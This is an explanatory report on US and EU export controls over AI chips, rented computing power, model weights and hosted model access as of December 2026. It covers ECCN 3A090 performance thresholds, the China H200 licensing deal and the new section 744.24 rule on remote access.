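# US and EU controls on AI chips, computing power and model access: scope, enforcement and points of conflict

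## What do the United States and the European Union control, and under which laws?

Export controls require a company to get a government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people, or for certain uses. Most of them concern dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, sensors, encryption products and some chemicals. The European Commission valued the dual-use trade that EU member states authorised in 2024 at €77.6 billion, about 3% of the EU's exports to the rest of the world.

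Since October 2022 the United States has intermittently widened its export controls to cover the chips that train and run AI models, mainly to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) traces that history. The EU began to address AI exports later and has done less about them. Its most developed AI law, the AI Act, concerns the systems and models that companies offer inside the Union.

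### Chips, computing time, weights and answers

An AI chip is a processor built to perform the many multiplications that AI models require. Data centres install these chips by the thousand. Each chip has a maker and a model number, so a government can specify which chips need an export licence and for which destinations. The US does this largely by processing power. Because chips are physical goods that have to pass through a port or an airport to leave a country, customs officers can inspect shipments, although smugglers do get some chips through.

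A developer in Shanghai can rent processors in a Malaysian data centre, send its training data over the internet and get back a finished model without moving any hardware. For years, US export law often allowed this even when the developer could not legally have bought the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

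BIS narrowed that gap with a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence is required for exporting the chips, not for renting out their computing power. An exporter needs one if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that this group has more than twenty members, including China. The exporter therefore has to consider who its buyer's customers are and who owns them. A data centre that takes on such a customer years after the chips arrived needs a licence at that point.

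A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model without its developer, and even a very large model fits on a portable drive. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so a theft or an unlicensed transfer may go unnoticed, and nobody can recall published weights. Sending weights abroad electronically can be an export under both US and EU law. Whether the sender needs a licence depends mostly on whether the weights match an entry on a control list. The US added such an entry, 4E091, in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would also have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the entry for weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

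With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only the model's output, such as text, code or an image, crosses the border to the user. In opinions about conventional software, BIS long held that a company did not "export" ordinary commercial or dual-use software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, provided that they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A model's answer that contained controlled technology would presumably fail the last condition. The Commerce Department departed from the spirit of those opinions in June 2026, when it ordered a halt to foreign nationals' use of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

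Control gets harder from chips to computing time, model weights and hosted access, because the authorities have less to inspect at each step. Chips and computing time both have a location, but a customer buying computing time may be anywhere, behind a chain of subsidiaries. A file of weights can be in many places at once, and a hosted model's answers differ every time. Hosted access is still the easiest to stop in one respect, since the provider can switch it off at any moment, which no one can do to a copied file. Sorting the users is the hard part. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Anthropic could not reliably tell its users apart by nationality in June, so it disabled both models for everyone.

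### Exit, entry and ownership

Governments can intervene at three points. They can control exit by requiring a licence before something leaves their territory or their technology changes hands abroad. They can control entry by setting conditions a product must meet before a company offers it on the home market. They can control ownership by reviewing a foreign investor's purchase of a domestic firm and blocking it or attaching terms.

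A Dutch manufacturer that wants to ship a chipmaking machine to China is subject to export controls. The AI Act, which controls entry to the EU market, applies to a Californian laboratory that offers its model to customers in France. If a foreign state fund wants a stake in an American chip designer, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, may review the deal. In the EU, member states screen such investments under a common framework.

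For AI, the US relies mostly on export controls, while the EU has built more controls on what enters its market. The AI Act lets European authorities regulate a model that an American company wants to sell in Europe, but not force the company to sell it there. A US export licence determines who abroad may have a chip, but does not govern how safely anyone uses the same chip within the US.

### Export, re-export and deemed export

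The United States controls dual-use exports under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* gives the basic definition of an export as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". A firm in Oregon exports a server when it ships it to a customer in Brazil, and an engineer exports a controlled design file by emailing it to a supplier in Taiwan.

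A re-export happens after the item has left. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) described it as a shipment or transmission, from one foreign country to another, of an item subject to the EAR, and that remains the core of the idea. If a distributor in Singapore buys American servers and sells them on to a company in Vietnam, that sale is a re-export, and the distributor may need a licence from Washington although neither party is American. US rules also cover a transfer within one foreign country, for instance when the Singaporean distributor sells to a neighbour down the road. (European readers may know "re-export" from EU customs law, where it means that non-EU goods leave the Union again.)

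A deemed export occurs when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's country. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, release includes visual inspection that reveals the technology, as well as spoken or written exchanges. The rule commonly applies in university laboratories, where a professor may need a licence before showing a doctoral student from abroad how a controlled process works. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that this is because working in a laboratory is an effective way to obtain sensitive technical information. US citizens, green-card holders and people with certain protected status are exempt.

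The deemed-export rule covers source code, the program text that people write and read, but not object code, the version that a machine executes. It is not obvious whether a file of model weights counts as source code or object code. The regulation determines a person's country by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Deemed Exports*, refers loosely to a person's "country or countries of nationality". Under the regulation, an engineer born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen is treated as Canadian.

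EU law has no category called a deemed export. The EU Dual-Use Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), covers items leaving the Union's customs territory, including software and technology sent electronically, and separately controls technical assistance. Under EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual use export controls*, anyone who ships, transmits or personally carries an item out of the Union is an exporter, including researchers. A scientist who flies from Munich to Dubai with controlled files on a laptop has therefore exported them.

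### Who decides

On paper, US power over these controls is concentrated in BIS, which writes the EAR, decides on licences and pursues violations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS can act quickly. It released the November 2026 rule in the middle of the month as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented, and the rule was in force by the 19th. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the rule's list of diversion risks after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS can also bypass rulemaking and tell a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence.

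Formal authority and actual authorship can come apart, though. The press release Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that US agencies now use for all AI, under an executive order.)

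The EU divides the same work among several bodies. The Commission keeps the common list of controlled items, Annex I of the Dual-Use Regulation, and amends it through delegated acts, a simplified procedure that gives the Parliament and the member states' Council two months to object. The Commission announced its latest changes on 14 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). They took effect more than two months later, on 20 November, according to *Check your material master*, a guide to the update from the customs-software company AEB. By coincidence, that was one day after the American rule, which had taken less than a week.

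Most of the list comes from international groupings such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on items by consensus. According to the German Marshall Fund analysis, these groupings are too slow for AI. The EU's 2025 update was the first to include items on which the groupings had not agreed, which Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* identifies as the "500" series. The advanced computing chips that the Commission added in 2026 are in that series, as item 3A501.

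National authorities, rather than the Commission, decide on export licences, so an exporter in Lyon applies to the French authorities and one in Eindhoven to the Dutch. For many listed items going to close partners, including the United States, an EU-wide general authorisation means the exporter doesn't have to apply for an individual licence. National governments also set the penalties, and they can control items that are not on the common list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that a member state notifies its own list to the Commission, which publishes it, and other member states may then require licences for the same items.

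Exporters' obligations differ between member states even for unlisted items. Luxembourg and Hungary, for example, require a licence as soon as an exporter has grounds to suspect a prohibited use, such as in a weapons programme (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). Member states have agreed on a common control list, but each makes its own licensing decisions because the Treaty on European Union leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each state.

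AI models are the exception to this pattern because the AI Office, a body inside the Commission, supervises general-purpose models directly under the AI Act. The Act sets heavier duties for the most capable models. The Commission therefore has more direct authority over American models entering the EU than over exports of European chips.

### Who depends on whom

No country makes advanced AI alone. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips that train frontier models, and American companies also develop the most powerful of those models. The chip designers rely chiefly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the chips. For its most advanced production, TSMC needs lithography machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells these machines. ASML gets their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany and builds their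 light sources in San Diego. European firms and governments buy American chips, cloud services and models.

Each side therefore has something that the other cannot easily replace, but US law reaches further abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. A chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in the Gulf can therefore need a US licence. BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for advanced chips in November 2026. The EU controls what leaves its own territory and claims no comparable power over other countries' products. Its strongest source of leverage is probably the Dutch government's licensing of ASML's machines, which the United States also wants to influence. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported on 30 November that a US bill threatened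 restrictions that could hit ASML. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, replied that Europe's own controls were effective and that there was "no leakage".

The table sets out the position in early December 2026.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip** | Yes, for listed chips, depending on destination and owner: EAR, under the Export Control Reform Act | In part: some advanced computing chips on the common list (Dual-Use Regulation), plus national lists |
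| **Time on a chip** | Yes, for large volumes supplied to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau: EAR § 744.24 | No dedicated export rule |
| **Model weights** | No dedicated entry since 19 November 2026; general EAR rules remain | No dedicated export entry; AI Act applies to models on the EU market |
| **Hosted answers** | No general rule; Commerce Department order for two models in June 2026 | No dedicated export rule; AI Act sets conditions for entry |

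## Which AI chips need a US licence, and for which destinations?

Whether an AI chip needs a US export licence depends on its performance, its destination and the home country of the buyer's ultimate parent company. The Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, needs a licence for China, Saudi Arabia and, since 19 November 2026, most buyers in Singapore. It generally doesn't need one for Germany, unless the buyer's ultimate parent company is Chinese.

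### How the US measures a chip

The EAR assign each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers, circuit boards and other assemblies that contain them fall under 4A090. Some servers also match older entries, for instance because they encrypt data. Those entries have ".z" paragraphs, so an exporter cannot avoid the chip rules by classifying a server that contains controlled chips as encryption equipment.

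The main yardstick is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length

In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. AI models consist largely of such operations. The factor of 2 is there because chip makers count the multiplication and the addition separately in their data sheets. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length stops a maker from changing the score by quoting a different format. If the formats still give different results, the highest result counts.

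Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit figure, about 1,979 trillion operations a second, gives the same TPP. Both are "dense" figures. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but these don't count towards TPP.

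The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon with three-dimensional transistors. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. Without this test, a maker could split a powerful design into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and leave the customer to connect them.

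The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) split 3A090 into two performance bands:

- **3A090.a**, the upper band, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b**, the lower band, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

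Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, has a TPP of about 5,300, so it is not exempt. Morrison Foerster mention no change to these thresholds in their summary of the November 2026 rule.

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to stay below these thresholds. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its die is as large as the H100's, so its performance density is only 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

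The H20's TPP is 15% of the H100's, but it can read about 4,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, against 3,350 for the H100. Training a model depends heavily on arithmetic speed, whereas a chip running a finished model to answer users' questions often spends much of its time waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory. The H20 was therefore poor for training but rather good for running finished models, a difference that neither TPP nor density reflects. BIS has since put some limits on memory. High-bandwidth memory, the fast type stacked beside AI processors, has its own entry, 3A090.c, and needs a licence for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries.

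### From one threshold to a world map

The controls began with letters to individual companies. On 1 September 2022, news emerged that the US government had restricted Nvidia's and AMD's sales of high-end AI chips to China, according to *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the full policy on 7 October in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which also required Americans to get a licence to support the development or production of certain chips in China.

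The 2022 version of 3A090 covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated much as TPP is now, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the processing power of its A100 and H100 but had slower connections. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that BIS overrated connection speed as a bottleneck, since chipmakers could understate it or make it adjustable. It also finds that BIS underestimated how much a developer could do with a large number of weaker chips, even if inefficiently.

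In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted the current criteria. It also extended licensing well beyond China, using three country groups in the EAR. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national-security concerns, such as Kazakhstan; D:4 covers those that raise missile-technology concerns, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates; and D:5 covers those under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also began requiring a licence for deliveries anywhere in the world to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

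The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, would have gone much further. It required a licence to export upper-band chips to any country, but eased that requirement by tier. Eighteen close partners faced few limits, while Macau and the arms-embargoed countries remained almost entirely cut off. For the countries in between, which made up most of the world, BIS planned to ration chips by computing power.

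Each middle-tier country would have had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year per buyer, or about 1,700 H100s, would not have counted against the allowance. Data-centre operators could buy far more if BIS vetted them first, but a vetted American operator had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule also placed EU member states in different tiers.

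The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, after protests from industry and US partners, but did not remove its text. The eCFR's *Regional stability*, the official online version of the relevant section, still showed a worldwide licence requirement for upper-band chips in June 2026. Exporters therefore had to work from a regulation that the government had abandoned, and they could not be sure which older rules it had replaced.

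In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS settled doubts by confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they operated (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

### Selling to China: blocked, allowed, taxed and halted

The H20 complied with the published thresholds, so BIS restricted it by letter, informing Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20, and any chip matching its memory or connection speed, now needed a licence for China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all. In August President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308. Lawyers doubted this was legal, because the US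 Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for licence applications. The Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

On 8 December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, this time for 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, and nearly seven times that of the H20, which Washington had blocked in April. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January 2026.

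The January rule kept the licence requirement but changed how BIS reviews applications. Until then, BIS presumed it would refuse an application to send such chips to China. It now judges applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The MI325X falls just below both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

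| Chip | TPP (approx.) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | US position on sales to China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Below the 3A090 thresholds; BIS imposed a licence requirement by letter in April 2025 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Licence needed; case-by-case review; Nvidia has stopped shipping |
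| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Licence needed; case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

An applicant must also meet conditions set out in the Federal Register. Its shipments of a product, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. The sale must not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The Chinese recipient must screen its own customers so that nobody on a US restricted list can use the chips remotely. The chips must also be tested in the United States before they leave for China.

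The testing requirement and the import tariff both bring the chips into the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs at the same time on semiconductors that meet the same performance thresholds. Nvidia's Taiwanese-made H200s therefore entered the United States, incurred a 25% tariff and then left for China. This route probably had a legal purpose, since the government may tax imports.

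In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had so far reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Official reluctance was apparently not the reason, since Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

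China also required import licences, which it granted case by case. The first deliveries to the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and Tencent arrived under these licences in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

Nvidia's sales of these chips to China then grew quickly, reaching $2.4 billion in its latest quarter, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast. Kress's announcement came a week after Jensen Huang, who had helped broker the arrangement, resigned as chief executive, and a day after BIS released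 its new rule. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the future of the licensing deal as in doubt.

Legally, though, a seller can presumably still apply to ship an H200 to China, since Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November rule does not include a repeal of the January policy. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule by saying "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). That is true of the B200 and its successors. For the H200, it describes Nvidia's conduct in December 2026 more accurately than it describes the regulations.

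### The five new countries

The November rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, and restored the earlier system based on Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, none of which is under an arms embargo. According to Johnson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted.

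A licence is now required to ship controlled chips to these countries or to transfer them within one. There is a large exception for American companies. If the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, the exporter only has to report the transaction. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian operator, or a French cloud company expanding into Singapore, has to apply for one. European companies get no equivalent exception, even if their home government is friendly to the United States.

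The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says governments that tolerate evasion might face consequences such as import restrictions, a lower status in the US export-control system and the blacklisting of companies involved. Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a conditional 30-day grace period, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

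The foreign direct product rule gives BIS authority over chips that never enter the United States. Its version for advanced computing, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR, applies to a foreign-made chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software. It also applies if the chip was made in a plant, or with a major piece of plant equipment, that is itself a direct product of such technology or software. TSMC's advanced factories use American machines for depositing, etching and inspecting layers of material, and its customers design their chips with American software. In practice, almost any chip powerful enough to fall under 3A090 meets at least one of these conditions.

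A chip that meets the test is "subject to the EAR", meaning that US export rules cover it, but whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination and the buyer. A chip that TSMC ships to Munich is subject to the EAR but normally needs no licence. If its owner later sells it to a buyer in Abu Dhabi, that sale needs one. The designer's nationality makes no difference, so a French start-up that has TSMC make its own AI chip design also needs a US licence to sell the chip to Abu Dhabi.

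Until 2025 this version of the rule applied only to chips bound for certain destinations or buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it worldwide, and that extension is still in force. When a chip is found somewhere it was not allowed to go, BIS therefore does not have to show that its first buyer was in a listed country.

Chip manufacturers also have to watch for customers who understate what they are ordering. A January 2025 measure, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) later corrected on a point of detail, requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for a data centre. They can rebut the presumption, for example if the Bureau has approved the designer. The November rule removes some of the ways to rebut it, depending on where the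 designer or its parent company is based, so a designer in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence now has fewer ways to convince TSMC that its order is harmless.

In the version of the regulation in force in June 2026, the licence requirements do not cover deemed exports. Under these provisions, Nvidia could show the technology for a controlled chip to a Chinese engineer at its Californian headquarters without a licence, but it would need one to email the same files to Shanghai.

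### What a buyer in the EU needs

When an EU-owned company buys controlled chips such as the H100 or B200 for its own data centre in the EU, the destination does not trigger a US licence requirement. Until 19 November, the worldwide licence requirement still formally applied, although it was not enforced.

BIS places 25 of the 27 EU member states in Country Group A:5, its list of closest partners, and Cyprus and Malta in the next group, A:6. Cyprus is less straightforward because BIS long listed it in D:5 as well, due to an old US arms embargo. The earlier rules exempted any D-group country that also appeared in A:5 or A:6, and Morrison Foerster describes the November rule as restoring those requirements. A shipment to Cyprus should therefore be exempt from the destination-based licence requirement, like one to France. It is less clear how the separate rule on headquarters treats a Cypriot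 company that buys chips elsewhere.

Within the EU, whether a buyer needs a licence depends more on who owns it than on which member state it is in. The Hungarian subsidiary of a Chinese carmaker needs a licence for an H100 in Budapest, while a Hungarian-owned company there does not. European buyers also need a licence to send the chips on to a listed destination, and may need one if their data centre supplies a large volume of computing power to Chinese customers.

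### The dispute over the controls

Training an advanced AI model takes a great many advanced chips at once. BIS justifies the controls by arguing that such models could help an adversary to develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. It can restrict the chips, though it cannot inspect what a Chinese laboratory does with a model. On this view, the controls work even if some chips get through, as long as Chinese developers have less computing power than they would otherwise have had, and pay more for it.

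Huang made the main industry objection to the controls for years. He said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument is that sales to China pay for American research and keep Chinese programmers dependent on Nvidia's software. If Nvidia withdraws, its Chinese competitors get both the revenue and the programmers, and can eventually sell to the rest of the world too.

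Supporters of the controls reply that China is pursuing self-sufficiency whatever the US does. Events in 2026 partly support this view. The US allowed H200 exports to China, but China then rationed the chips while domestic ones were taking over the market. Persuading the US government would therefore not have been enough for Nvidia to keep that market. The industry can answer that four years of US restrictions are one reason China no longer wants to depend on American suppliers, though I know of no way to determine how large a reason.

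Both camps can cite Chinese chip manufacturing as evidence. In September 2023 the Chinese technology company Huawei released a phone with a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC on a 7-nanometre process. According to CSIS, this was well ahead of the 14 to 16 nanometres at which the US had tried to hold China. The phone shows that controls did not stop Chinese engineers from advancing, but it is weaker evidence about data centres, which need much larger chips in much larger numbers.

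The H200 policy was an attempt to gain revenue and influence by selling China a chip one generation old while withholding the newest. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects that the policy gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, improving its chances of developing frontier models, under conditions that are hard to enforce. How much that matters depends on quantity. A few thousand H200s would change little, but the 50% cap rises with American demand, so higher Nvidia sales in the US would have allowed Chinese laboratories to buy more.

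## Who may rent computing power from controlled chips?

A Chinese company that cannot legally buy H100s can still rent a few hundred in a data centre outside China without a US licence. Since November 2026, renting the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s has required a licence, even if the data centre is in Malaysia or France and no American company is involved. The EU has no comparable rule for Chinese customers.

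### Why renting escaped the controls

The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a cloud customer ordinarily receives none of these from the provider. The customer uploads data and a program, the provider's chips run the program, and the customer downloads the result. BIS therefore treated the provider as supplying a service rather than exporting an item.

In November 2023, BIS extended its licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* describes this measure as an end-user control, which means it depends on who receives the chips. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to install H100s in its own building in Johor. But if a Malaysian-owned company installed the same chips next door and rented all of them to the subsidiary, nobody needed a licence,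 on the usual reading of the law.

Companies built businesses on this difference. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes one of them, Megaspeed of Singapore, which supplied Chinese companies with computing power from chips in Southeast Asian data centres. US officials also suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China.

One argument for tolerating such rentals is that the provider keeps the chips and can cut off a customer at any time. Another is that the income goes to companies outside China that buy American hardware. But a developer can train a model without possessing the chips. Once training ends, it can download the weights and keep them, so cutting off its access then achieves little.

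### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. Providers would also have had to keep records such as payment details and internet addresses, and hold their foreign resellers to the same requirements. They would have had to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would have let the department restrict particular customers or countries, but it did not ban rentals in general.

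BIS took comments until April 2024 and appears never to have issued a final rule. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty. The identification duty rests on an earlier order Trump signed in January 2021, so BIS could presumably still revive that duty.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 addressed rented computing power through controls on the weights of the finished model. A cloud provider could in some cases have aided and abetted a customer's violation of these controls, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if one was needed. BIS dropped this approach when it abandoned the rule.

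On the day it announced that decision, in May 2025, BIS also issued a policy statement on training AI models. BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence to send chips to a foreign cloud provider if the supplier knew both that the provider would use them to train models for companies from arms-embargoed countries and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning relied on older rules about dangerous end uses. It still did not cover ordinary commercial rentals unless someone could show the military connection.

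The Remote Access Security Act, a bill from the New York Republican Michael Lawler, would amend the underlying statute to let BIS control remote access to listed items as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress. Lawler reintroduced the bill in 2025, telling colleagues that renting gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions. ABC News reported on 16 November 2026 that the House had passed this version too. It still needed the Senate's approval.

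BIS also added conditions on remote use to its January 2026 policy for selling H200-class chips to China. Besides screening by the Chinese recipient, the Federal Register text requires the applicant to list remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. These conditions help BIS see who will use a particular shipment, but they do not apply to chips that a company in Malaysia bought without needing a licence.

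### How section 744.24 works

The November 2026 rule put the new control in section 744.24 of the EAR. BIS applied the control to the chips, which it already had authority over, and did not regulate the rental contract itself.

According to Morrison Foerster, section 744.24 covers items in 3A090 and 4A090, the related ".z" entries, and the associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. On this description, it also does not cover the H20, which falls below the 3A090 thresholds, so it does not seem to prevent a Malaysian company from renting out thousands of H20s.

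**Knowledge.** Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what it knows about the data centre's customers. In the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from deliberate avoidance of the facts. If a distributor sells 2,000 B200s to a new company in Johor whose only visible customer is a laboratory in Hangzhou, it cannot protect itself by not asking about the laboratory. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly.

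The control applies if the customer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore counts as Chinese, but a Chinese graduate student renting a few chips from Munich on a university account does not. The control covers both direct and indirect access, so a Chinese group cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean reseller. It applies to data centres "wherever located", although Johnson describes it as restricting sales to data centres in arms-embargoed countries.

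Computing power is "significant" above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. BIS counts the computing power at a single data centre or across "linked data centres", which are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A provider that runs 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Jakarta as one system for one Chinese customer therefore exceeds the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they supply to such customers from the rest.

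BIS is less clear about how to count several customers. It refers to "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another. A provider that rents 300 H100s in the same building to each of three unrelated Chinese firms needs a licence if BIS adds the chips together, but not if it counts each firm separately.

Section 744.24 can apply to a data centre that takes on such customers after its chips arrive, because the EAR already treat a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if the item doesn't move. The operator needs a licence once its services to these customers exceed the limit, even if it had no part in the original export.

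**Foreign-made equipment.** Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product is normally outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25%. But if a server built in Europe contains an American-origin chip covered by the control, BIS still applies the control to the chip, however small its share of the server's value.

**Recommender systems.** The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on a social network. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, can presumably rent as many chips as it likes to rank videos, but it cannot use the exception to train a chatbot. The same chips can do both jobs, and cloud providers do not usually inspect what their customers run, so a provider may have to rely on what ByteDance tells it.

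BIS will decide case by case on licence applications that involve renting out computing power, which is more lenient than its policy on some direct sales. For example, it presumes it will refuse a licence to send B200s to China, but it has announced no such presumption for a Malaysian data centre that wants to rent B200s to a Chinese company.

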